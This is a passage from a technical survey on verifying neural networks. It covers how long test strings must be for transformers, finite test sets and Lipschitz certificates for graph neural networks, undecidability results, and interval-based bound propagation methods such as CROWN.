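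In GPT-2, for instance, one implementation cuts a tensor into pieces of width 512, while the other cuts it into three equal pieces. These operations are equivalent if the tensor's width is 3 × 512 = 1,536, but not if it is 2,048, because the first would then produce four pieces. Emerge makes the width of 1,536 a precondition of the rule that equates them, and uses an SMT solver to prove the rule for any number of words in the input.

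Emerge cannot always obtain such a proof. vLLM computes attention in a single kernel that the solver cannot analyse, so Emerge validates the corresponding rule with random tests. Any argument for a whole model that uses this rule is no more certain than those tests. Emerge found 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new problems that the developers confirmed.

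## How long test strings must be for transformers

Most language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each input symbol, or token (typically a word or part of a word), with a list of numbers. Each layer then updates the list at every position in two steps. In the attention step, each of several heads scores the earlier positions, turns the scores into proportions with a softmax, and uses the proportions to average the lists at those positions. A small network then processes the list at each position separately. Every position uses the same weights, so one transformer defines a function on strings of every length.

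If two transformers give the same outputs on every string of up to N symbols, must they also agree on all longer strings? The same question comes up in training, where one transformer computes the right answers and the other has learned to match it on short strings. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters were trained on 15-digit additions but could not add 20-digit numbers.

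The length complexity N(c) is the smallest test-string length that is always enough for transformers with descriptions of size at most c. An algorithm can compute an upper bound on N(c) for every c only if equivalence between the transformers is decidable, so whether such a bound can be computed depends on the kind of transformer.

### Counting programs and Diophantine equations

C-RASP is a small programming language based on counting, which attention does well. An attention head that gives every earlier position the same score outputs the proportion of those positions with some property. At each position, a C-RASP program can count how many symbols so far have a property, add and subtract multiples of such counts, compare the result with a constant, and combine such comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". The property may itself depend on a count, and a program's depth is how deeply its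 counts are nested. The program accepts a string if its final test is true at the last position.

For example, a program of depth two can recognise balanced brackets nested at most four deep. It checks that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets is between 0 and 4 at every position and 0 at the end.

C-RASP programs accept the same sets of strings as transformers that round numbers to a fixed number of bits except inside attention, where the sums stay precise. Yang and colleagues proved that these programs have no computable bound on length complexity, even at depth two, so two-layer transformers of this kind have none either.

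Their proof uses Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients for which only whole-number solutions count. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. Yang and colleagues turn each equation into a program that accepts a string only if the string spells out a solution:

1. Break the equation into steps of the form x = c, x + y = z and x·y = z, adding new variables where necessary.
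2. Represent the value of each variable by the number of times a letter occurs. To check x + y = z, the program compares the number of x's plus the number of y's with the number of z's.
3. Spell out each multiplication in blocks. For 2·3 = 6, the string is xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY, without the spaces. It contains two x's, three y's and six z's.
4. Join the strings for all the steps with separators, and check that each variable has the same value wherever it appears.

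The third step uses capital letters because counts in C-RASP always start at the beginning of the string, so a program cannot count the letters in one block separately. At every y, the program checks that the number of z's minus the number of Z's equals the number of x's. At every Y, it checks that the numbers of z's and Z's are equal. The difference therefore returns to zero after each block, and the next block must again contain exactly two z's.

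The finished program accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. An algorithm that decided whether two programs are equivalent could therefore determine whether the equation has a solution by comparing the finished program with one that rejects every string. No algorithm can do this for every equation, so the length complexity has no computable bound.

Short equations can have very large solutions. The smallest whole-number solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with y above zero has x = 1,766,319,049. A string that encodes this solution must contain the letter for x² about 3.1 × 10^18 times. The program for this equation fits on a page, yet on all shorter strings it gives the same answers as a program that rejects everything. An algorithm can solve equations of this type, but there is no general method for other equations.

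Let B be any computable function, however fast it grows. For infinitely many sizes c, there are two programs of size at most c that agree on every string of length up to B(c) but differ on some longer string. If this happened for only finitely many sizes, correcting B at those sizes would give a computable bound on the string length needed to tell programs apart, and no such bound exists. The result concerns the worst pairs of programs, and many other pairs differ on very short strings.

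### Classes with a computable bound

Chen and colleagues found bounds for simpler programs. Their one-layer programs read zeros and ones and accept a string of length n with k ones if a·k − b·n − d > 0, where a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T and a is positive. With a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0, the program accepts strings with more ones than zeros. For these programs, the sufficient length grows at most in proportion to T².

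They also studied a restricted class of two-layer programs. The first layer has K heads, each of which tests whether the proportion of ones so far exceeds a fixed fraction. The second layer counts how often each test succeeded and compares a weighted sum of these counts with a multiple of the string's length. For this class, it is sufficient to test strings up to a length of at most T raised to a power proportional to K. This is consistent with the negative result because programs in this class cannot compare a count with a constant such as 4. Yang and colleagues prove that no such program can recognise balanced brackets up to a fixed depth, whatever K and T are.

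Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, studied limit transformers, which are idealised transformers with no maximum input length. Information about position repeats with a period Δ, and a head can respond to the distance between two symbols only if it is at most τ. For two such transformers with one layer and p bits of precision, agreement to within ε on all strings up to some length N implies agreement to within a constant multiple of ε on all strings, where

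N = O(max(2^(p/γ), L²·Δ⁷·s⁶·τ²/ε²)).

In this formula, s is the number of distinct symbols, L measures the size of the weights, and γ is the smallest gap between the highest score a head can give and any lower score. The first term can dominate. With 8 bits of precision (p = 8), 2^(p/γ) is 256 if γ = 1 but about 4.3 billion if γ = 1/4.

The proof replaces each long string with a short one that has nearly the same effect on both transformers. Limit transformers multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the string's length, so on strings longer than 2^(p/γ), rounding removes every position except those with the highest score. The head then takes a plain average over these positions, so its output depends almost entirely on the proportions of different symbols among them. If the head averages over a million symbols, of which 624,183 are a's, a string with 624 a's among 1,000 such symbols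 gives nearly the same average. Each transformer therefore produces nearly the same output on both strings, and since the two transformers agree on the short string, they nearly agree on the long one.

Izzo and colleagues also proved a bound for two-layer transformers with unlimited precision, but it grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights. In their experiments with one- and two-layer transformers, the error levelled off as the test strings got longer, at a lower value when the training strings were longer.

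The guarantee is only approximate, so two transformers could still give opposite answers if their outputs lie close to the cutoff between yes and no. Yang and colleagues suggest that a related restriction explains why the two-layer bound can exist. In a limit transformer, the small network at each position has a bounded slope, so a tiny change in its input causes only a small change in its output. One extra a in a million symbols changes the proportion of a's by about a millionth. The Diophantine construction requires telling equal counts from unequal ones on arbitrarily long strings, which such a network cannot do reliably.

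Real hardware also rounds inside attention, so a transformer can count only up to a fixed limit. Yang and colleagues show that under this limit the length complexity is exponential in the transformer's size, and that no smaller bound is possible in general. For example, a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can recognise strings with at least 2^p a's. With p = 16, it rejects every string of up to 65,535 symbols, so only a string of at least 65,536 symbols can distinguish it from a transformer that rejects all strings.

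The upper bound comes from translating each transformer into a logical formula built from statements about what has occurred at earlier positions. The formula may be exponentially larger than the transformer. If any string satisfies such a formula, then so does one whose length is polynomial in the formula's size. The statement "the two transformers give different answers" can be written as such a formula, so if the transformers differ on any string, they differ on one of at most exponential length.

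### Fixed-precision transformers as automata

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives explicit formulas for a sufficient length. In the paper's model of a transformer, all numbers belong to a finite set F, and each position attends only to earlier ones. If a head adds too many positive numbers, the sum overflows, so the head can count positions of a given kind only up to a fixed limit r. The transformer can therefore use only a finite list of yes-or-no facts about the past, such as whether at least three a's have occurred. Each fact can change from no to yes but never back.

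A finite automaton can therefore track two transformers at once. Its states record the facts, and it enters a disagreement state as soon as the transformers' outputs differ at any position. It may stay in a state for many symbols, but it never returns to a state it has left.

Suppose one transformer outputs 1 on strings that start with a and later contain a b. The other outputs 1 only if another a also follows that b. On the string aaaab, the automaton changes state at the first a, stays in that state for the next three a's, and enters the disagreement state at b. Deleting those three a's gives ab, on which the transformers also disagree.

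The general proof works the same way. In a shortest string on which two transformers disagree, every symbol must change the automaton's state, because deleting a symbol that left the state unchanged would give a shorter string on which they still disagree. The string is therefore no longer than the automaton's height, the largest number of state changes in any run. If C is at least the height, transformers that agree on all strings up to length C agree on all strings.

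Henry and colleagues prove two upper bounds on the height and let C be the smaller one:

C₀ = r·(L₁·D₁·|F|^(d₁+1) + L₂·D₂·|F|^(d₂+1)) + 1

C₁ = (rL + s)! / ((rL)!·s!)

The two transformers have L₁ and L₂ layers, and L is the larger of these numbers. The first transformer has a list of D₁ numbers at each position, and each of its heads handles d₁ of them. The corresponding numbers for the second transformer are D₂ and d₂. |F| is the number of values in F, and s is again the number of symbols.

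C₀ is the number of facts that can change. A position affects one coordinate of a head's output through the d numbers that determine its score and the one number that the head averages. This gives |F|^(d+1) kinds of position for each of the D coordinates in a layer, and the transformer counts each kind up to r. The final 1 accounts for entering the disagreement state. C₁ comes from counting how often a record of which symbols have occurred, and after which others, can change along a string. It does not depend directly on D or |F|.

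With two symbols and rL = 10, C₁ is 12!/(10!·2!) = 66. C₀ is above 160 even for the smallest possible F, {0, 1, +∞, −∞}, so C = 66. There are about 1.5 × 10^20 strings of up to 66 symbols. The transformers give an output at every position, so a run on a 66-symbol string also tests all its prefixes, which halves the number of runs. At a billion runs per second, the test would still take more than 2,300 years.

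Better proofs could lower these bounds, but the bounds would still depend on precision and depth. Henry and colleagues construct pairs of two-layer transformers of fixed width that first disagree on strings of length k + 2, where k grows in proportion to the number of values in F. In another construction, the length at which two transformers first disagree grows in proportion to the number of layers.

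### Random strings and the trade-off with length

Random testing needs far fewer strings but supports a weaker conclusion. Whenever the automaton can still leave its state, at least one symbol makes it do so, so a random symbol does this with probability at least 1/s. After enough random symbols, the automaton has probably reached a state that it can never leave. Further symbols then can't change whether the transformers disagree on the string.

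Henry and colleagues give a bound for strings drawn uniformly from all those of length up to K. Let s be the number of symbols and q be ln(1/ε), and suppose K is at least s·(C + q + √(q² + 2Cq)). If the transformers disagree on at most a fraction ε of these strings, they disagree on less than a fraction 3ε of the strings for any larger maximum length. For C = 66, s = 2 and ε = 1%, a maximum length of 192 is enough.

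A second inequality covers every choice of K. Let a(K) be the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. When the maximum length increases beyond K, the rate of disagreement can grow by a factor of at most s/((s − 1)·a(K)). From this factor, one can calculate how many random tests must all pass to give 95% confidence that the transformers disagree on less than 3% of random strings at every larger maximum length. For C = 66 and two symbols, the results are:

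| Maximum length K | Largest growth in disagreement | Random tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 65 or less | No limit proved | No number is enough |
| 66 | 1.5 × 10^20 times | 1.5 × 10^22 |
| 100 | 2,200 times | 220,000 |
| 132 | 3.7 times | 370 |
| 192 | 2 times | 200 |

At 66 symbols, testing every string would take less computation. Tripling the length to almost 200 symbols reduces the computation enough for a laptop to finish in seconds. But the conclusion applies only to uniformly random strings. Two transformers that disagree only on strings beginning with twenty a's differ on about one random string in a million, at any length above twenty. They would almost certainly pass all 200 tests, and the 3% guarantee would still be true.

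The same trade-off applies to training. Henry and colleagues analyse a learner that draws random weight settings until one fits all the training examples. The number of examples it needs is inversely proportional to a(K), so increasing the maximum length from C to s·C reduces that number by a factor of at least s^C/2. For a fixed total number of training symbols, the best maximum length is close to s·C.

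They checked these predictions by training ordinary 32-bit transformers on three kinds of task. The first was to recognise strings that begin with a and contain at least k alternating blocks of a's and b's. The second was to report whether all k symbols of an alphabet had appeared. The third was to list, at each position, which symbols had followed the current one earlier in the string.

Henry and colleagues ran each setup with ten random seeds and kept only the runs that got every training string right. They then tested each model on 2,000 new strings, some of them five times as long as the training strings. They counted a string as correct only if the model got every output right. When they compared tasks by the number of examples required, they chose training lengths at which most strings were informative. For an alphabet of 15 symbols, they chose a length of 62, at which about 80% of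 random strings contain all 15.

Harder versions of each task generally needed more and longer examples. The size of the trained model had no consistent effect, even though the theoretical bounds grow with it. When the training data was fixed at 8,000, 10,000 or 20,000 symbols in total, the most accurate models were generally trained on fewer, longer strings. The experiments support the predicted shape of the trade-off, but they cannot confirm the values of the bounds, which are far too large to test at 32-bit precision.

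### Proofs that cover every length

A tester who can read the weights might try to prove a property for strings of every length without running any tests. A basic case is the emptiness problem, deciding whether a transformer accepts any string. For example, to verify that a model never gives a forbidden answer, one must show that the set of strings leading to that answer is empty.

The Diophantine construction shows that this problem is undecidable for transformers with precise attention sums. Yang and colleagues also report earlier results by Sälzer and colleagues that emptiness is undecidable for two classes of transformers. In the first, heads average over all the positions with the highest score, and precision grows with the logarithm of the string's length. In the second, heads average over all positions equally. C-RASP can express less than either class, so the undecidability of emptiness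 for C-RASP is a stronger result.

Emptiness becomes decidable if each head reads only the position with the highest score. Yang and colleagues report that Bergsträßer and colleagues proved the problem EXPSPACE-complete for these unique-hard attention transformers. An algorithm can always answer the question, but in the worst case any such algorithm needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. Emptiness is also decidable for the fixed-precision transformers of Henry and colleagues, because checking every string up to length C is enough.

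### Applying the bounds to deployed language models

The bound C holds for any two transformers in the class, regardless of how they got their weights. The idealised learners matter only for predicting whether training will produce a model that matches the target. The theory assumes that a learner always finds a perfect fit, but ordinary training adjusts the weights step by step and may not find one. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which trained transformers worked on strings three to twelve times as long as the training strings, but they note that performance always declines at some length.

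Testers face a greater obstacle because both functions must belong to the class. The bound applies to a language model only if a transformer of known size would answer every input correctly. Such a transformer exists for the three experimental tasks, but nobody can specify one for answering questions about medicine or law.

The numbers are also far too large for practical use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the same rL = 10, C₁ is about 2.7 × 10^40. C₀ does not depend on the vocabulary, but with 16-bit numbers and 64 numbers per head, it has more than 300 digits. Henry and colleagues present their formulas as a guide to how the requirements grow, not as practical limits. They leave open whether training at much lower precision would make the values realistic.

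The fixed-precision results leave out explicit information about each symbol's position, which deployed models usually receive. If this information were unrestricted, no finite test length would be enough, because a model could behave differently only at a position beyond the longest test string. Izzo and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring positional information to be periodic and local.

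Henry and colleagues extend their result to attention heads limited to the last W positions. The automaton must then store up to the last W·L symbols, which multiplies C₀ by R = W·L + 1. The guaranteed probability of progress falls from 1/s to 1/s^R. With two symbols, two layers and a window of ten positions, it falls from one in two to about one in two million. Henry and colleagues do not analyze rotary position encoding, which they describe as harder to treat and which many current language models use.

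## Finite test sets for graph neural networks on graphs of any size

Izzo and colleagues could replace a long string with a short one because a limit transformer's output barely changes when the proportions of symbols change slightly. The same idea gives finite test sets for functions of real numbers and for networks that process graphs of any size.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is a bound on how much its output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose a model f has constant B_f, its target g has constant B_g, and every possible input x lies within distance r of some test point t. The test points are then a cover of radius r. If the error is at most e at every test point, then for every x

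|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(t)| + |f(t) − g(t)| + |g(t) − g(x)| ≤ B_f·r + e + B_g·r.

The tests measure only the middle term. The two constants limit the others.

Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, both constants are 2, and the error is at most 0.01 at each of ten tests, placed at 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. Every input is within 0.05 of a test, so the error is at most 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.21 everywhere. No smaller bound would hold in every case, because f could rise and g could fall at slope 2 until halfway to the next test, and then both could return. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 requires r = 0.01, and therefore 50 tests. A constant of 2 rules out the earlier network f + 1000h, which had a bump of slope 1000.

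The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If the distance between two points is the largest difference in any one coordinate, each test covers a cube 0.02 wide, so d inputs between 0 and 1 need 50^d tests. That is 2,500 tests for two inputs, about 10^17 for ten, and about 10^1,332 for a 28-by-28-pixel image.

### Covering graphs of every size

A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges, like towns joined by roads. A message-passing graph neural network keeps a list of numbers at each node. In each layer, it updates all the lists as follows:

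1. For each neighbour of a node, a small network turns the neighbour's list and the length of the connecting edge into a message.
2. An aggregation rule, such as the sum, mean or minimum, combines the messages entry by entry.
3. A second small network computes the node's new list from the result, often together with its old list.

Every node uses the same small networks, so one set of weights works on graphs of any size. After K layers, a node's output depends only on what lies within K edges of it.

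Some aggregation rules allow a finite cover even though a node can have any number of neighbours. Suppose each neighbour sends one number between 0 and 1 and the layer takes the minimum. Rounding each number to the nearest of 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95 changes the minimum by at most 0.05. Repeated values don't affect a minimum, so the result depends only on which of the ten values occur. The 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 possible non-empty sets of values therefore cover every node with at least one neighbour. A mean depends only on the proportions of different values, so a finite selection of proportions is enough.

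Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues turned this into a general theorem in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026). They call a family of models a finite Lipschitz class if, under some distance between inputs, every model has a finite Lipschitz constant and the inputs have a finite cover at every radius. Networks qualify if they aggregate with a maximum, a minimum, a mean or a normalised sum (the sum divided by the number of nodes in the graph). The numbers on nodes and edges must stay within a fixed range, but the graphs can have any size.

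### A certificate that depends on the weights

A tester cannot learn a model's Lipschitz constant from finitely many outputs, because a narrow, steep bump might lie between the tests. Wittig and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound B from the weights. For an ordinary feedforward network, one such bound is the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the most that its table of weights can stretch a list of numbers. They add a penalty, called a regulariser, to the loss:

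loss = average error on the tests + η·ReLU(B − B*).

Here B* is a bound for the target, and η sets the strength of the penalty. To guarantee an error below ε, the theorem uses a cover of radius r = ε/(6(1 + B*)). Let N be the smallest number of tests in such a cover. If the loss is below both ε/(3N) and εη/(6(1 + B*)), the model's error is below ε on every input. The first limit contains N because the loss averages the errors over the tests, and the error on one test could be N times the average.

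For inputs between 0 and 1 with B* = 2, ε = 0.05 and η = 1, the radius is 1/360, N is 180, and the loss must be below about 0.000093. The error on any single test is then at most 0.017, and moving from a test to the farthest input it covers adds about 0.011. The total is 0.028, well below ε.

This is a white-box certificate, since it needs the weights as well as the test results. The bound B can be far too high. The network 100·ReLU(x) − 100·ReLU(x) always outputs 0, but its layers have norms of √2 and 100√2, so B is 200. Methods that bound a network's outputs over a whole region can be more precise. An overly high B can prevent the theorem from certifying a good model, but it cannot cause a bad one to be certified. The theorem also assumes that weights with B no greater than B* can match the target as closely as desired, which is hard to establish for standard feedforward networks.

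Wittig and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show how to construct the test set and that finding a cover may take a lot of computation. In the example with minima, a node has one of ten values and its neighbours have one of 1,023 sets of values, which makes 10,230 cases for one layer. With two layers, each neighbour could be in any of those cases, so the same construction would allow up to 2^10,230 sets of neighbours, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

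### Shortest paths from K + 1 small graphs

For the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest routes from a source node, Wittig and colleagues give a tiny, explicit test set. The source starts with the number 0 and every other node with a very large number. At each step, a node adds each neighbour's number to the length of the edge between them, then takes the smallest of these sums and its own number. After K steps, each node's number is the length of the shortest route from the source that uses at most K edges. A layer with minimum aggregation can carry out one step exactly.

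The test set for K steps contains K + 1 graphs, each a path of K edges. In one of them, the first node starts with the number a and all edges have length 0. In each of the others, the first node starts with 0, a different edge has length a, and the rest have length 0. For K = 2, the starting number and the two lengths are (a, 0, 0), (0, a, 0) and (0, 0, a). The correct output at the last node is always a.

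The loss again includes a penalty, this time a weighted sum of the absolute values of all the weights. When the loss is close to its minimum, the penalty has pushed any negative weights and added constants (biases) close to zero. If all the weights are non-negative and the biases are zero, every number in the network is non-negative, so ReLU changes nothing. The output along a path is then

γ₀z₀ + γ₁z₁ + ... + γ_K z_K,

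where z₀ is the starting number and the other z's are the edge lengths. Each test measures one coefficient, because the output should be a and the network gives γ_k·a. Once all K + 1 coefficients are known to be close to 1, the network must add up the lengths along any path almost correctly, and its minima select the shortest.

The theorem states that if the loss is within ε of its minimum, for ε up to 1/2, the output at every node of every graph is within ε(x + 1) of the true K-step distance x. For ε = 0.01 and a distance of 250, the error is at most 2.51. The graph can have any size and any non-negative edge lengths, but the guarantee covers only K steps. If the shortest route has 40 edges, a network certified for two steps cannot find it in a single pass.

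The proof also places extreme demands on η and a. If the small networks have m layers and there are N training examples, it requires

η ≥ 2K·e^(m(K² + 3K)) and a ≥ 4mKNη.

With two steps, small networks of two layers, and three examples, η must be at least 1.9 billion and a at least 93 billion. The network's weights don't need to grow, since a correct network can use weights of 1. But the minimum loss is then about 39 billion, and training must get within 0.5 of it. 32-bit floating-point numbers can't represent so small a difference, because near 39 billion they are 4,096 apart.

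Wittig and colleagues offer two ways to avoid the exponential condition on η. The condition disappears if the network has no biases. For networks with biases, they outline a proof that uses every path twice, with lengths a and 2a. A bias adds the same amount to both outputs, so subtracting one from the other removes it.

Another restriction is that each minimum must compare single numbers, not lists. Suppose two routes of equal length give a node the messages (0, a) and (a, 0). The entry-by-entry minimum is (0, 0), so a network that adds the two entries would output 0, although both routes have length a. Wittig and colleagues conjecture that adding one specially designed graph to the test set would solve this problem.

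### Counting weights instead of measuring them

*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave the first guarantee of this kind. Its training loss includes a penalty proportional to the number of nonzero weights. A network with two message-passing layers, each using small two-layer networks, needs at least 10 nonzero weights to compute two Bellman–Ford steps correctly on the paper's test graphs. If the network's loss is close enough to the minimum, it cannot have more than 10, and so it must implement the algorithm.

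Such a penalty is not differentiable. Reducing a weight from 0.5 to 0.1 leaves the count unchanged, so gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps that lower the loss, cannot use it. Nerem and colleagues therefore trained with the sum of absolute values, which their theorem does not cover. Wittig and colleagues' theorem uses a penalty of that kind and needs fewer test graphs, but Nerem and colleagues' theorem allows extra layers and minima over lists, and it does not need an enormous η.

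Nerem and colleagues also prove a result without a penalty, for a one-layer network with only five parameters tested on eight paths of one or two edges. If every output is within ε/20 of the correct value, the network's error on one Bellman–Ford step is at most ε(x + 1) on every graph. This black-box certificate works because the network's formula contains only two ReLUs. Each either outputs zero or leaves its input unchanged, which gives four possible linear formulas, and the eight graphs rule out the wrong ones. A larger network could pass the tests and still have large errors on inputs between them.

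### Results on larger graphs

Wittig and colleagues trained two-layer networks to carry out two steps, using small path graphs and a few variations on them, then tested them on graphs with up to 1,024 nodes and random edge lengths from 1 to 100. The score is the average of |output − x|/(x + 1), so lower is better. The mixed set contains random, complete, star-shaped and path-based graphs. In the last column, the input did not mark the source node.

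| Nodes | Random graphs, 6.4 neighbours on average | Random graphs, 10% of pairs joined | Mixed graphs | Mixed graphs, source unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0035 | 0.0034 | 0.0032 | 0.8393 |
| 256 | 0.0033 | 0.0037 | 0.0033 | 0.8368 |
| 1,024 | 0.0030 | 0.0038 | 0.0033 | 0.8217 |

A score of 0.0033 corresponds to an error of 0.33 at a distance of 99. The scores barely change with size, as the theorem would predict, but they are averages, so a few errors could still be large. The experiments also fall outside the theorem's conditions. They used η = 0.1 and a = 50, and the first layer took minima over lists of 16 numbers.

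Two layers were not enough for three steps, as a two-layer network trained on that task scored 1.54 on mixed graphs with 64 nodes. Running the two-step network twice to get four steps worked much better, with a score of 0.0040.

Nerem and colleagues' experiments suggest that the penalty matters most when a network runs repeatedly. On graphs with 1,000 nodes, the average relative error after one pass (two steps) was 0.0035 with the penalty and 0.0183 without it. After three passes (six steps), it was 0.0041 with the penalty and 0.0951 without it.

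Neither paper proves that training will bring the loss close enough to its minimum. A tester can still apply the theorems to a trained network by comparing its loss with the minimum, which is known in each case. If the loss is too high or another condition fails, the tester gets no certificate rather than a false one.

### Sums over unlimited numbers of neighbours

Wittig and colleagues' general theorem does not apply to aggregation by ordinary sum. If every neighbour sends the number 1, the sum is the node's number of neighbours, called its degree. Suppose the degree has a finite Lipschitz constant L for some measure of distance between inputs. For any radius r and any whole number q greater than 2Lr, complete graphs (in which every pair of nodes is joined) with q + 1, 2q + 1, 3q + 1, ... nodes have nodes of degree q, 2q, 3q, .... Nodes from two different graphs differ in degree by at least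 q, so they are at least q/L apart. This is more than 2r, so no test point can be within r of both. Each of the infinitely many graphs therefore needs its own test, and no finite cover exists.

An unlimited number of neighbours is an obstacle for any certificate that relies only on slopes. Suppose one network outputs s, the sum of the messages, and a second outputs s − ReLU(s − 1000). Neither has a slope above 1, and they agree at every node with up to 1,000 neighbours. At a node with a million neighbours, the first outputs 1,000,000 and the second 1,000. Limiting the number of neighbours would restore the finite cover, and a different kind of penalty might exclude the second network.

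PageRank, the method behind Google's original ranking of web pages, has the same difficulty. In each step, every page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, and a page's new score is 0.15 plus 0.85 times the sum of the shares it receives. If 1,000 pages link only to one central page and every score starts at 1, the central page's score is 850.15 after one step, and adding more pages raises it without limit. Wittig and colleagues list PageRank among the algorithms that suit mean aggregation, but their formula averages the neighbours' scores instead of adding their shares. Since every score starts at 1, each step gives 0.15 + 0.85·1 = 1, so the scores never change and the example is trivial.

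Standard message-passing networks cannot compute some quantities, whatever aggregation rule they use. One example in the paper is the minimum total weight of a set of edges that connects all the nodes. This minimum is 9 in one six-node graph and 7 in another, but the nodes of the two graphs have matching surroundings at every depth, so every standard message-passing network gives both graphs the same output.

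### Exact execution by rounding

When a network runs the same step many times, small errors can build up. In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) prevent this by storing only zeros and ones. After each local calculation, a step function replaces negative outputs with 0 and all others with 1. As long as every output has the right sign, this removes the errors before the next round.

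Each node writes only to a slot that no other node within two edges uses, so messages don't mix when the network adds them. If no node has more than D neighbours, each node has at most D + D(D − 1) = D² other nodes within two edges, so D² + 1 slots are enough.

Each training example is an instruction for a single node, such as copying a stored bit into the node's slot, rather than a graph. The number of examples grows in proportion to the amount of data a node stores and sends, and to D². Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues prove that the average of enough networks trained on these instructions can execute without error every algorithm in which nodes use only their own data and messages from their neighbours. The probability of success can be as close to 1 as desired, and the number of networks needed grows only logarithmically with the number of nodes and rounds.

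Unlike the Bellman–Ford theorems, this result covers what gradient training produces, but it assumes infinitely wide networks. It therefore predicts the outcome of training but does not certify a particular finite network. Rounding leaves only finitely many local states, so a tester could certify a finite network by trying them all. If a node stores 20 bits, 1,048,576 tests check every local step, and therefore every run on every graph whose data fit in those bits. The number of bits limits the distances a node can store and, for some algorithms, the number of nodes in the graph.

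### Which properties an algorithm can verify

A tester with no target algorithm may only want to know whether any graph makes a network give a forbidden output. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proved that no algorithm can decide this for every network that sums over neighbours and then over all nodes, if the graphs can have any size.

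Their proof uses a puzzle that Emil Post published in 1946. The puzzle gives a set of tiles, each with one word at the top and one at the bottom. The aim is to find a sequence of tiles, with repeats allowed, whose top and bottom words spell the same string. For example, with the tiles aab/aa, b/abb and ba/bb, placing the first, third, first and second tiles in a row spells aabbaaabb on both lines. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a solution exists.

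Sälzer and Lange represent the two lines as two chains of nodes, with extra nodes and edges that show where each tile begins. The network gives a node the value 0 if its surroundings follow the puzzle's rules and a positive value otherwise. The total is 0 only if every node follows the rules, so some graph produces the output 0 exactly when the tiles have a solution. This is consistent with the certificates above, because they apply to networks close to a known target and may be inconclusive, while a decision procedure would have to answer correctly for every network.

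The problem becomes decidable if the output concerns a single node and no node has more than a fixed number of neighbours. The output of a K-layer network then depends only on a tree of depth K around the node, which has finitely many possible shapes. With two layers and at most three neighbours per node, the central node has up to three neighbours, each with zero, one or two others beyond it, which gives 20 shapes. For each shape, the calculation is an ordinary ReLU network whose inputs are the numbers on the nodes, so a complete verifier can either find a violation or prove that there is none. Any violation on a tree is real, because the tree is itself an allowed graph. Proving the property for all 20 shapes therefore proves it for allowed graphs of every size.

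With three layers there are 286 shapes, and with two layers and up to ten neighbours there are 184,756. If the specification can require one node joined to all the others, the problem is undecidable again, because the network can use that node to check the whole graph. Sälzer and Lange leave open exactly where between these cases verification becomes impossible.

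## Proving a property for every setting of the weights in a region

To check one of those tree shapes, a verifier must cover infinitely many node values with a finite calculation. Most verifiers do this by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. If the weights are also represented as ranges, one calculation covers infinitely many models.

Consider a network with one input x and two hidden units:

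y = v₁·ReLU(w₁x) − v₂·ReLU(w₂x − 1).

Let all four weights be 1, and let x be any number from −2 to 2. Interval bound propagation works through the network layer by layer:

1. The first unit receives a number in [−2, 2], so it outputs a number in [0, 2].
2. The second unit receives a number in [−3, 1], so it outputs a number in [0, 1].
3. The output y is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

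This proves that no input in the range gives an output above 2, without running the network on any of them.

When x is 2 and each weight can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, the first unit outputs a number in [1.8, 2.2] and the second a number in [0.8, 1.2]. Multiplying by v₁ and v₂ gives [1.62, 2.42] and [0.72, 1.32], so y lies in [0.30, 1.70] and is positive for every network in this region. With a margin of δ instead of 0.1, the lower bound on y is 1 − 7δ, so y stays positive if every weight differs from its original value by less than 1/7.

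These bounds are exact because each weight occurs only once in the formula. They become loose if x also varies. For x in [−2, 2] and weights in [0.9, 1.1], the method gives [−1.32, 2.42], but the true range is [0, 1.70]. The lower bound of −1.32 would require x to be 2 in the second unit and at most 0 in the first.

### Tightening the bounds

This error grows with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* gives the example of a layer that turns x₁ and x₂, both in [−1, 1], into x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Both results lie in [−2, 2]. If the next layer adds them, the sum is 2x₁, which also lies in [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4] because it treats the two results as independent. After 20 layers that each take the sum and difference, the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

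A method called CROWN avoids this by expressing each bound as a linear function of the original inputs, so that terms can cancel. A ReLU is not linear if its input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, so CROWN places it between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

In the two-unit network with all weights equal to 1, the first unit is at most x/2 + 1. With α = 1/2, the second is at least x/2 − 1/2. Subtracting gives y ≤ 1.5, which is better than the interval bound of 2, though the true maximum is 1. With α = 1, the bound would be 3. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can make a proof fail but cannot prove a false property. An extension called α-CROWN uses gradient descent to improve the slopes.

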